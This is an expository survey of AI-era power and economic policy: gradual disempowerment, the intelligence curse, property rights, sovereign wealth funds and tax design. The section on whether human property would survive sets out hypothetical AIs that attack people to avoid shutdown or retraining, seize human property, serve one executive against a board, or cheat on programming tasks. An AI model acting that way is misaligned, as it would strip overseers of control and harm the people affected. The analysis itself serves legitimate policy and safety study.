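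Resistance is also likely, because most powerful people would lose out if one small group gained control, and they have the means to stop it. Seizing one government would not give the group control of the world, since no country produces much more than a quarter of world output. The plan works best for a group with much better AI than anyone else, but no company had a clear lead among public models in late 2026.

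### When nobody takes power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without anyone plotting to take it. Institutions serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is the more important safeguard, although it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

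Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so firms mostly make what people want. If income moves from workers to AI operations, firms will make more of what those operations need. That shift could start before AI can do the work. Students might avoid ten years of medical training because AI may be better than human doctors by the time they finish. Hospitals would then be short of doctors and have to rely on AI sooner.

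Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading after its human followers have suffered or lost interest. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example that did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and these posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney spread partly because it was easy for machines to copy.

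The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI fills these roles, ministers may still formally make decisions, but they might depend on AI to interpret the law and predict which policies would work. Citizens might need AI just to understand the rules. Protest would also lose much of its force if the police could predict and prevent it.

Each of these losses makes the others worse. A company that replaces its workers has more money to spend on lobbying and advertising, both of which tobacco companies used for decades. If the lobbying weakens the rules on automation, the company can replace more workers. If its advertising makes people comfortable with AI in every role, fewer voters will object. People who spend much of their time with AI companions may also find it harder to organise with each other.

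If the government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people can afford to live, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes and can threaten their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy's failure to serve people becomes a problem that only the state can solve, and the state now has less reason to solve it.

A rough model shows how much depends on these connections. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the three areas, and automation removes two points a year from each. The loss in each area might also grow by 10% of the average loss in the other two, as when companies use their wealth to weaken regulation. Or it might shrink by the same amount, as when voters force the government to restrain companies.

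| Year | Influence left if losses spread | If areas don't affect each other | If areas repair each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| 10 | 68 | 80 | 87 |
| 15 | 36 | 70 | 84 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 82 |

If the three areas repair each other, influence never falls below 80. But after five years the outcomes are still too close to tell apart reliably, especially since influence is much harder to measure than in this example. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws.

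The argument that losses spread is plausible, but it doesn't show that they spread faster than people can repair them. Democracies have passed labour laws, broken up monopolies and restricted tobacco advertising, often against rich opponents. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those victories came while companies and governments still needed people. They also think that any firm or country that kept people in charge when doing so was less efficient would lose out to competitors.

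The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve while society changes around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such gradual scenarios share. The assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could cause unrest, new restrictions or a collapse in investment, any of which might slow AI down. A slowdown might give people more time to respond, but it could also give a small group an excuse to take emergency powers.

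It is also uncertain how bad the result would be. In the milder version, people stay rich and comfortable but have little say in how society develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more creative than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In the worst version, people cannot afford land, energy or food, and humanity could go extinct.

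### The intelligence curse

In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the state's side of this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A government that relies on oil revenue has less need for productive citizens, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. AI could give governments the same kind of income.

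Suppose a government spends $10,000 a year on a child's schooling for 12 years, or $120,000 in total. Schooling raises the child's later earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years, and the government takes 30% of that in tax. It gets back $240,000, so it would pay for the schooling even if it cared only about revenue. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $2,000 a year, the government gets back only $24,000, and the child's education depends on somebody valuing it for its own sake.

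Kulveit and colleagues explain that oil money also helps rulers stay in power. People who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and rich families. A government funded by AI companies could do the same, and it would depend on people even less than an oil state, which still needs human soldiers and officials.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's institutions when the oil money arrives probably matter a great deal. But Norwegians also work and pay taxes, which makes Norway an incomplete test of what would happen if nobody had to work. The Gulf monarchies show another possible outcome, in which citizens often receive generous benefits but have little power to choose or remove their rulers.

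### Would support for people without work last?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) warns against being too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including many who are elderly or disabled. These payments have lasted for generations, and nothing in principle prevents them from continuing when everyone is in that position.

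But the elderly are an imperfect example. They vote in large numbers, and younger people support their pensions partly because they expect to need pensions themselves. Payments to disabled people are better evidence, since disabled people are a minority with less political power. But most of the voters who approve these payments have leverage from their work, and no country has yet tested whether support survives when hardly anybody has that leverage.

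Trammell and Ho describe how the rich might stop each other from cheating on taxes. Suppose an owner could save $10 million by cheating on this year's taxes but would lose $100 million if caught. Cheating loses money on average if the chance of being caught is above 10%. The other owners keep funding the courts that catch cheats because they would face the same penalty if they stopped. This system can work even if none of them needs anybody's labour.

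Its weakness is that the owners could all agree to change the rules. Such an agreement would be very hard to arrange among ten million owners but easy among ten. Whether public support survives therefore depends partly on how concentrated wealth becomes.

People can also receive support without gaining power. Facing a communist threat, South Korea's government redistributed half the country's farmland in 1949, but the country became a lasting democracy only decades later. The success of welfare states is therefore better evidence that people would have enough to live on than that they would have a say in government.

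### Could people still disrupt the economy?

People who produce nothing can still have leverage if they can stop others from producing. That is how poor people gain the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. An automated economy would have many weak points, such as power lines and data centres, and its owners might rather share their wealth than guard them all. But robots could guard them cheaply, and threats of sabotage could make the public more willing to accept mass surveillance.

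Trammell and Ho suggest a legal form of disruption, in which citizens own some of the machines and each has a switch to turn off their share. Using the switches together would be like going on strike. They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that doing it badly would be very dangerous, since a hacker or foreign enemy might use the switches.

Fast growth would also weaken such a strike. If 30% of the machines stopped in an economy that doubled every year, the other 70% could grow back to the original total in about six months. The strikers would keep their leverage only if new machines had switches too. Owners would have a strong incentive to build machines without them, so citizens would again have to rely on the government, this time to inspect new factories.

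Disruption seems useful as a backup for people who already have political rights. It works much less well as a replacement for those rights, because whoever controls the police can usually take away the means to disrupt.

### AI that works for citizens

AI could also make citizens more powerful. A person with a good AI adviser could read a 1,000-page budget in minutes, find out who benefits and contact others who would lose from it. 80,000 Hours notes that AI might make governments more transparent and help combine millions of people's preferences into decisions, which could allow more direct democracy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI delegates to represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow.

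These tools help only if they serve the citizen's interests. In the Apex AI scenario, everyone has an adviser, but the advisers share the bias of the companies they should help people monitor. Advisers from several independent developers would be safer, as would open models that outsiders can inspect. Citizens might still be at a disadvantage if governments and large companies had better models or thousands of times as much computing power. But checking for wrongdoing can be easier than hiding it, and one convincing leak can be enough to expose it.

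Institutions could also prepare before people lose their leverage. Governments could require military AI systems to put the law above any individual's orders, and require several officials to approve dangerous orders. Outside auditors could check AI systems for secret loyalties, and different parts of government could use models from different developers so that one corrupted model could not control them all. Most of these measures would be a small burden compared with giving up AI, and they would also help against AI systems that pursued their own goals.

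80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards once they became inconvenient. Britain's poor faced the same problem when the elite offered them money, because a promise made under pressure is worth little if the other side can break it once the pressure has gone. Safeguards are therefore most valuable if they are hard to reverse, and the best time to demand them is while strikes, votes and refusals still work. Making safeguards permanent is also risky, because any mistakes in them could not be corrected.

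Gradual disempowerment is harder to guard against because there is no single order that people could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on AI's authority and taxes on its profits, but they expect these mostly to delay disempowerment. Each limit reduces efficiency somewhat, so firms have a reason to evade it, and countries have a reason to abandon it if their rivals do. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

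### Would the rulers' character matter?

If a few people ended up in charge, everyone else's lives would depend heavily on what those people wanted. One optimistic argument is that powerful people are only modestly worse than average. Most people care at least a little about strangers, and a ruler whose machines could make almost anything would give up very little by helping them. Much of the suffering under past rulers came from greed, fear of rivals or incompetence. Russian nobles mostly exploited their serfs for money, and many of the worst famines under dictators resulted from terrible advice. A ruler with secure power and an honest superintelligent adviser would have less reason to exploit anyone and would make fewer mistakes of this kind.

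The argument has some force, but it depends on who gets power. Suppose 1% of people would be cruel rulers. If such people are twice as likely as others to gain absolute power, about 2% of absolute rulers will be cruel. If they are ten times as likely, about 9% will be. Someone who seizes power deliberately is probably a worse risk than someone who happens to be running a company when its AI overtakes its competitors' AI.

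Sharing power even among a few people could reduce the danger considerably. If each potential ruler has a 5% chance of being cruel and five of them decide by majority vote, the chance that at least three are cruel is only about 0.1%. This assumes that their characters are independent, which seems doubtful if they chose each other. The five could also split and fight for control, and competition for power tends to make people behave worse.

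No ruler has ever had fully secure power, so we can't tell from history whether it would make rulers kinder. Secure rulers might reflect and improve over centuries, or they might stop listening to anyone who disagreed with them. An honest AI adviser would help only a ruler who asked for the truth, and the ruler could always order it to be more flattering.

Even a kind ruler would leave other people without political power. They might live very well, but they would have no way to correct the ruler's mistakes or remove a worse successor. Good character would protect people even less from gradual disempowerment, because a kind company director who refused to hand decisions to AI might lose out to a competitor who did.

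## Would human property survive alongside far more capable AIs?

A shareholder without a job can live on dividends only if somebody makes the company pay them. Most economic models of full automation assume that somebody will. Inequality among human owners matters a great deal if shares and land titles remain enforceable, but hardly at all otherwise. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel accepts that once AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. If they don't survive, a share that had risen a thousandfold would be worthless, and governments could not tax AIs to support anyone.

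### The case against

A company share is a database entry that has value because courts and police enforce the owner's rights. If AIs become much stronger than any police force, they will decide whether that enforcement continues. They could take human property, as the Spanish took gold that the Aztecs could not defend.

An AI with its own goals would probably have other uses for people's land and energy. An AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to honour the distribution of shares that existed when it took charge. An AI loyal to one chief executive would ignore a board that tried to dismiss the executive, even if the board clearly had the legal right. Even an AI that never broke a contract might end up with everything, because it could persuade people to sign their property away. Having many AIs might not help either, because they could respect each other's property but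 not people's, much as people ignore the boundaries that dogs mark on trees.

The main reply is that AI companies are instead trying to build an AI that behaves like a good employee, serving its users, obeying the law and following published instructions. Shareholders, officials and safety staff would all object if an executive tried to rewrite those instructions for personal gain. Rewriting them secretly would require replacing the safety staff, retraining every important model and relying on nobody to tell the government. If an AI that behaved like a good employee became superintelligent, the existing property system might survive simply because nobody had time to replace it.

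This reply assumes that developers can make AI follow instructions reliably, although models still sometimes cheat on programming tasks. It also protects the people who write the instructions more than ordinary shareholders. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, wealth still exists, but a small committee controls the AI. Under such a committee, the 50 million pension savers would keep their dividends only as long as the committee allowed it.

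Another reply is that many animals respect territory without courts. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this with a game in which two animals compete for a resource. If winning the resource adds 4 points and losing a fight subtracts 10, two animals that always fight average −3 each. Two that fight only for what they already hold average 2 each, and a newcomer that always fights averages only 0.5 against them. Respect for possession can therefore spread without kindness or police, but only if fights are dangerous for both sides. A newcomer that won every fight unhurt would get 4 every time, and a superintelligence might be in that position.

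### Why each side might strike first

Some writers think people's property would be safer if AIs could own property too. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law makes conflict between AIs and people likely because an AI belongs to its developer. A company would rather run an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has reason to shut down or retrain the latter AI. An AI that wants to pursue its own goals will expect this and try to prevent it. Since governments would back the company, the AI has reason to disable people in general.

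Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a game with illustrative payoffs. An attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the AIs, and an attack by AIs includes anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

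If people hold back, AIs get 5,000 if they attack and 3,000 if they also hold back. If people attack, AIs get 1,000 if they attack and nothing if they hold back. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A law against deleting them might help. If it moved 1,500 from people to AIs whenever people exploited AIs that submit, the AIs would prefer submitting (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and people would still get 3,500. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, no such law would work, because AIs would need more than 1,000 to submit, and that would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

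The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty either, because no court would be left to hear the case if one side broke the treaty and won.

### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. At ten trades a day, reaching that total would take less than six months.

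In the model, an attack cancels whatever the attacker gained from earlier trades. In practice, an AI could make 1,667 trades, keep the proceeds and then attack. Only the value of future trades can restrain it, which depends on how patient the AI is and how long it expects trade to last. All future trades together are worth 30,000 if each is worth 0.01% less than the one before, but only 3,000 if each is worth 0.1% less. In the second case, attacking is worth more even if trade could continue forever. Salib and Goldstein leave out this kind of discounting and suggest that it would generally just require more trades. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade.

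Fear could still cause a war, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, even when lasting peace would be best for both. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep it only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. If peace is worth 12,000, a 12.5% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights while AIs are still weak. People would be giving up a chance to exploit them, which would make the offer of peace more believable.

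Trade can keep the peace between people and AIs only if both sides expect large gains from future trade, courts enforce promises against both, and neither side can win a war without heavy losses. In Carlsmith's example, two rivals would accept a 60–40 split because a war would leave both worse off. But if AIs had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of all resources, they could expect to gain about 98% of those resources by fighting. They would then reject any settlement that left people with more than about 2%. Since people own nearly everything now, even a peaceful settlement could mean giving up most of it.

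Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither study involved a group whose work had become worthless to the other.

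Property rights could also make AIs more dangerous, because an AI could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself until it no longer needed peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein would limit how AIs improve or copy themselves and require them to disclose information such as how they use computing power. A reader of the forum post *AI rights for human safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. They might, even without attacking humans, if they reinvested all their income while people spent much of theirs.

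### When people have little left to offer

Trade protects people only while AIs want something from them. At first people would have a lot to offer, including factories, power stations, chips and physical work. Patel argues that AIs could build their own civilisation in the desert, but would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying power from people. The benefit to AIs of trading with people would shrink as AI-run factories multiplied.

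Comparative advantage could keep human work useful for longer. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. She gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long. AIs can copy themselves, so they might have plenty of time but too few chips. If a server repair would use computing worth $500 to an AI, and a person would do it for $100, the AI should hire the person, however much better it is at repairs.

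The benefit disappears if people use up a resource that AIs are short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Suppose keeping a human repairer alive during a job takes 5 kilowatt-hours and a robot can do the same job with 2. An AI short of energy would gain by using the robot and, if it could do so easily, taking the energy that people were using. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. In an economy that doubled every year, a new shortage could soon follow.

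Comparative advantage explains why AIs would gain by hiring people, but not why they wouldn't rob them. Suppose people own $400 trillion of property, and AIs gain $1 trillion a year by employing them. If investments return 20% a year, that gain is worth $5 trillion today. AIs would gain more by seizing the property, even if they lost the workers, unless the attack cost them more than $395 trillion in damage and risk. So human labour would be weak protection for human wealth long before the labour became worthless.

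Salib and Goldstein point out that cooperation in their model depends on trade having no fixed end. If both sides knew that human work would be useless by a certain year, AIs would have less reason to keep the peace after that year. People would then have a reason to strike before it, and AIs would have a reason to strike even earlier.

### Would AIs protect a legal system they use?

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason for AIs not to take human property, even if human labour were worthless. (Assadi works for Mechanize, the company behind *Life after work*. Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers.) Alaskans own about $1 trillion of property, and the other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. If other Americans owned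 $150 trillion of property, a 0.7% fall in its value would cancel the gain. AIs whose savings were protected by the same laws as people's would face a similar loss if they robbed people.

Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took almost all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80%. But war also damaged the Russian economy, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work they still needed.

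In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could limit their theft to those who produce nothing, and every working AI would still feel safe. Assadi replies that today's best AIs will eventually be obsolete too, so they wouldn't want a rule that lets others take the savings of the obsolete. His argument holds only if AI progress continues, older AIs care about keeping their property, and they can't stay useful by upgrading themselves. Filan suspects they could, since engineers can inspect and change an AI much more easily than a human brain.

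The protection is also much stronger when people own a small share of total wealth than when they own a large one. AIs gain from a seizure if people's share is larger than the fraction of total wealth that the seizure would destroy. If people own half of everything, a seizure must destroy more than half of all wealth to be unprofitable, but if they own 1%, destroying slightly more than 1% is enough.

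Historical examples conflict on whether rulers can rob one group without frightening the others. Edward I expelled England's Jews when loans came due, and English property law survived. But when the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused, foreign traders became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they might never recover their loans.

Assadi's most worrying example is Tasmania, where nineteenth-century British settlers killed much of the native population, sent the survivors to a penal colony and took everything. The two peoples shared no legal system, and the British found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. By contrast, Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, though it is far richer and better organised. Assadi concludes that human property is safer if many different kinds of AI join the human economy gradually and cannot coordinate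 perfectly. Assadi gives only a 5–10% chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, whereas Forethought considers some form of intelligence explosion fairly likely.

Under Assadi's proposal, people would no longer own AIs, but they could still own land, chip factories and the companies that train AIs. Those companies would recover their costs only if their AIs chose to repay them. Assadi sees this as an advantage because it would give companies a commercial reason to train AIs that want to repay them.

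Patel similarly compares AIs to American taxpayers. People with six-figure incomes give up about 20% of their pay to support the old, mostly because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. If the tax were 99%, many would leave. The comparison is limited because taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs will never become human. A commenter on Patel's essay adds that groups that lost all their economic power, such as Europe's aristocrats, have rarely if ever kept their political power.

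### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a more cautious arrangement, the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. This would help courts, which cannot punish an AI without identifying it. That may be hard because a single task might involve dozens of copies of several companies' models, and some copies might be gone before anyone complained.

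Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, without which its actions would have no legal force. A public registry would show what each of its AI agents was allowed to do, such as spend up to $10,000 before a certain date. The law would eventually require AI agents to use an A-corp for significant dealings with the public, and businesses would have to check the agents' credentials.

The AIs in charge of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, because others might waste the company's money. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act consistently and avoid fines, even if none of their AIs cares about the law.

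An A-corp might give its AIs only a small stake in the legal system, because the human owner could take all the profits and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay successful AIs a "salary" by letting them use some company assets for their own goals. But an owner could stop paying at any time, so these AIs would have less to lose by rebelling than AIs that owned property. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) would keep treating AI as property and give ownership of an untraceable AI to the first person to take control of it.

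The main objection is that successful A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by putting more of the economy under AI management. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a good record.

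The registry would be an improvement, because a government has to find a company before it can tax or fine it. But the reply holds only if people keep enough political power to pass and enforce these laws, and gradual disempowerment threatens that power.

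## How could income and control over capital be spread?

A government that can still tax AI-run companies could send every citizen a cheque or give every citizen a stake in the companies. Either might bring a citizen $10,000 in the first year, but the two would differ later if a company moved abroad or a new government wanted to save money.

### From charity to off switches

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy gives them none, because the machines' owners choose to share some of their income. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and either pays the dividends to citizens, as Alaska does, or spends them on public services, as Norway does. Universal basic capital gives citizens their own income-producing assets, such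 as shares in an index fund. The most extreme proposal adds a switch that lets each citizen shut down their part of the machinery.

| Proposal | Who holds the votes in firms | Who receives the profits | If the state stops cooperating | If firms stop cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Owners, who give some away | Little changes | Payments end |
| Basic income | Private owners, under laws made by elected politicians | Owners, who pay tax that funds the payments | Payments end | The state can fine them, unless they leave |
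| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, for its stake | The state, then citizens | Payments end, but a later government could restart them | The state can vote against managers, even after a move abroad |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, for their shares | Citizens | It must seize the shares or stop enforcing them | Citizens can vote against managers or sue |
| Basic capital with switches | Citizens | Citizens | Citizens can stop the machines | Citizens can stop the machines |

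The ranking is only approximate. A democratic state whose fund owns 30% of a company could have more influence over it than 50 million citizens with a few shares each, most of whom never vote their shares. Universal basic capital could also consist of non-voting shares, which would give citizens income but no control over companies.

A public fund can offer some of the security of private ownership if people have a legal right to its payments. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova compares two funds. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil wealth, but residents don't own any of the fund, so the state can cut the payment in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue. Tribal law gives members a right to the money, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow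 up.

*The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in the major AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values that stake at $7 trillion, or about $26,000 for each of 270 million adults. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each adult would get just over $1,000, about as much as Alaska's oil fund pays each resident in a lean year. That is too little to live on, but the payment would rise with the companies' profits.

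Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, see government shareholding as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares pay out when people need the money. The insurance is cheap only if the government gets the shares before their price reflects the boom, or takes them without paying. Taking them once would not discourage investment already made, but investors might expect the government to do it again.

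Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually support sovereign wealth funds. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a fund to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This is a serious concern because a government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly.

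### Capital or cash?

The case for cash is that people know their own needs. Someone with a basic income could buy bonds, shares or a family farm, or could spend it all and trust that the next payment will arrive. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still hand out capital instead.

People might save too little, or invest badly, because they are used to always being able to go back to work. Russia's experience in the 1990s supports this worry. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people needed money and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Yelizarova notes that a similar scheme in Czechoslovakia went better, helped by a public education campaign and a more stable economy.

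Widespread ownership also makes it harder for a few rich people to dominate politics, which protects other people as well as the owners. Buyers would tend to ignore that benefit to others. Suppose a share with a vote costs $102 and one without costs $100, and both pay the same dividend. One citizen's vote will almost never change a company's decision, so each citizen is better off saving the $2. If they all do, the richest investors end up with all the votes.

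The last reason is that a large fund can investigate private companies that small savers cannot afford to investigate, and can vote its shares on behalf of millions of people who would struggle to coordinate. The state could probably also install off switches more cheaply than citizens could by negotiating with each company.

Growiec and colleagues argue that citizens should not be able to sell their basic capital or accumulate other people's, because otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again. The restriction makes basic capital more like a basic income with voting rights. It would also leave people stuck with shares in a failing company unless their capital was held in a broad fund.

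### Taxing consumption

The government has to pay for either policy unless it seizes the shares. Korinek and Lockwood favour a consumption tax at a constant rate while people still do most of the consuming. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. Without tax, an owner can spend $1,000 today or $1,200 next year. If a 100% tax doubles prices, the owner can buy $500 of goods today or $600 next year. Waiting still brings 20% more, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. In an economy without wages, it works like a one-time tax on the wealth people already have.

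A high tax rate with equal payments to everyone could make consumption nearly equal. In the table, one of ten people owns all the capital, and the economy makes 100 units of consumer goods a year.

| Consumption tax | Owner's consumption | Each other person's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 100% | 55 | 5 |
| 300% | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| 900% | 19 | 9 |

Rates like these would encourage smuggling and black markets. For comparison, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes. If evasion keeps the consumption tax well below the rate equality would require, they would add some tax on capital.

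Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax with equal payments doesn't discourage saving. But it leaves owners with all their capital and the power that comes with it. The people who save most would still end up owning nearly everything. And if owners expected a later government to cut the tax, they could put off spending until then.

### Taxing capital and inheritance

Trammell and Patel therefore favour taxing capital itself, at higher rates for larger fortunes. In the earlier example of two families, one family's wealth grew by 18% a year and the other's by 10% because the first reinvested more. An annual tax of about 7% on the first family's wealth would keep it from pulling further ahead.

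Redistribution would slow growth much more than it does today. When capital does all the work, an economy grows only as fast as the owners of capital add machines. With a 20% return and everything reinvested, the capital stock grows about 9,100-fold in 50 years. If a tax takes half the return and the people who receive the money spend it, the stock grows 117-fold. Everyone is still far richer, but the economy is almost 80 times smaller than it would have been without the tax.

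Some economists would accept that drawback. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that most countries already tax dividends, interest and company profits, and argues that such taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate. He also doubts that a basic income is the best way to help people who lose their jobs, and suggests subsidising work they find meaningful. Korinek and Lockwood reply that paying people only when they work makes sense if work has benefits they overlook, such as social contact or political stability.

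Inheritance taxes should do less to discourage saving. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, and many people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby.

In a fast-growing economy, an inheritance tax would have to be very high to make much difference. A family whose wealth grows by 18% a year multiplies it about 143-fold in 30 years. A 50% tax would then take away only about the last four years of growth. If people lived much longer, the tax would also come due less often.

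Trammell and Patel also consider making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would limit how fast fortunes grow without looking like a tax. A limit on the share everyone else could spend would stop families from using up assets they could never replace.

### Taxing land and other scarce resources

A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and landlords can't move their land abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would tax radio frequencies, satellite orbits and unique datasets in the same way. They would also tax monopoly profits if governments can tell them apart from the normal reward for investment, which is often hard. A heavy tax on rare earths, for example, would discourage companies from looking for new deposits, even though the supply looks fixed.

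The main limit of taxes on land and other natural resources is how much they could raise. Natural resources earn about 5% of income, and the taxes couldn't take more than that because nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded the rent. In an American economy producing $40 trillion a year, taking the whole 5% would give each adult about $7,400. If the economy grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, each adult would get about $74,000. Resource taxes could therefore eventually prevent poverty, but the owners of the machines would still receive the other 95% of income.

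### When machines own the capital

A consumption tax raises little if AI systems, or owners who already have everything they want, reinvest almost all of the economy's output. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI-owned capital to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at around 4%.

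Suppose AI systems own capital of 100 that would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A 4% tax pays people 4.8 in the first year, and the payment then grows by about 15% a year. A 10% tax pays 12 at first, but the payment grows by only 8% a year, so the lower tax pays more each year after about 14 years. The best rate is 4% under one assumption about how much people would value being far richer later, and about 11% if they value it less.

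Weinzierl asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let people tax them, and nothing in the model explains why they would. The tax makes more sense for AI systems that own property under laws people can still enforce.

### Why capital flight gets easier

Today a factory needs local workers, so its owner has a reason to stay even when taxes rise. Robots could run the same factory almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters, where no government could easily tax it.

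Owners could escape a tax by building their next machines elsewhere, without moving the ones they have. Suppose an investor has $1 million of capital in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor maintains the existing capital there but adds no more. The table shows how long it takes for the investor to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other.

| Annual return | If only profits earned in the low-tax country go into new capital there | If profits from both countries do |
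|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 7 months |

If capital returns 5% a year, a government has years to notice that its tax base is shrinking and negotiate with its neighbours. At 100%, it might lose most of its tax base before the next budget. Wear and obsolescence speed up the loss. AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, so an owner who stopped replacing them would have only about half the value left in the high-tax country after two years.

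International agreements could prevent this, but tax havens would be harder to punish than they are today. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to uncooperative banks. The United States had the leverage because Switzerland needed its business far more than the reverse, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make cheating easier to detect and promises easier to keep, but they call this hope tenuous.

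Governments could instead tax what is hard to move. People are much less mobile than factories, which is another advantage of a consumption tax. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' payments into a basic capital fund on their sales in a country, so that moving a factory wouldn't reduce the bill. Owning shares also helps, because they pay dividends wherever the company goes.

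### Which policies suit which future

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in several scenarios. They find that the source of the money matters more than the payment itself, because paying everyone the same amount leaves the gaps between people unchanged.

| Scenario | What happens without new policy | What Growiec and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Inequality rises, then falls back towards its old level | Basic capital and capital taxes reduce inequality, and taxes on AI services help only at first |
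| AI takes over some essential tasks | Inequality again rises and falls back, but the rise may last longer | The same policies work, but cash payments must rise with capital income |
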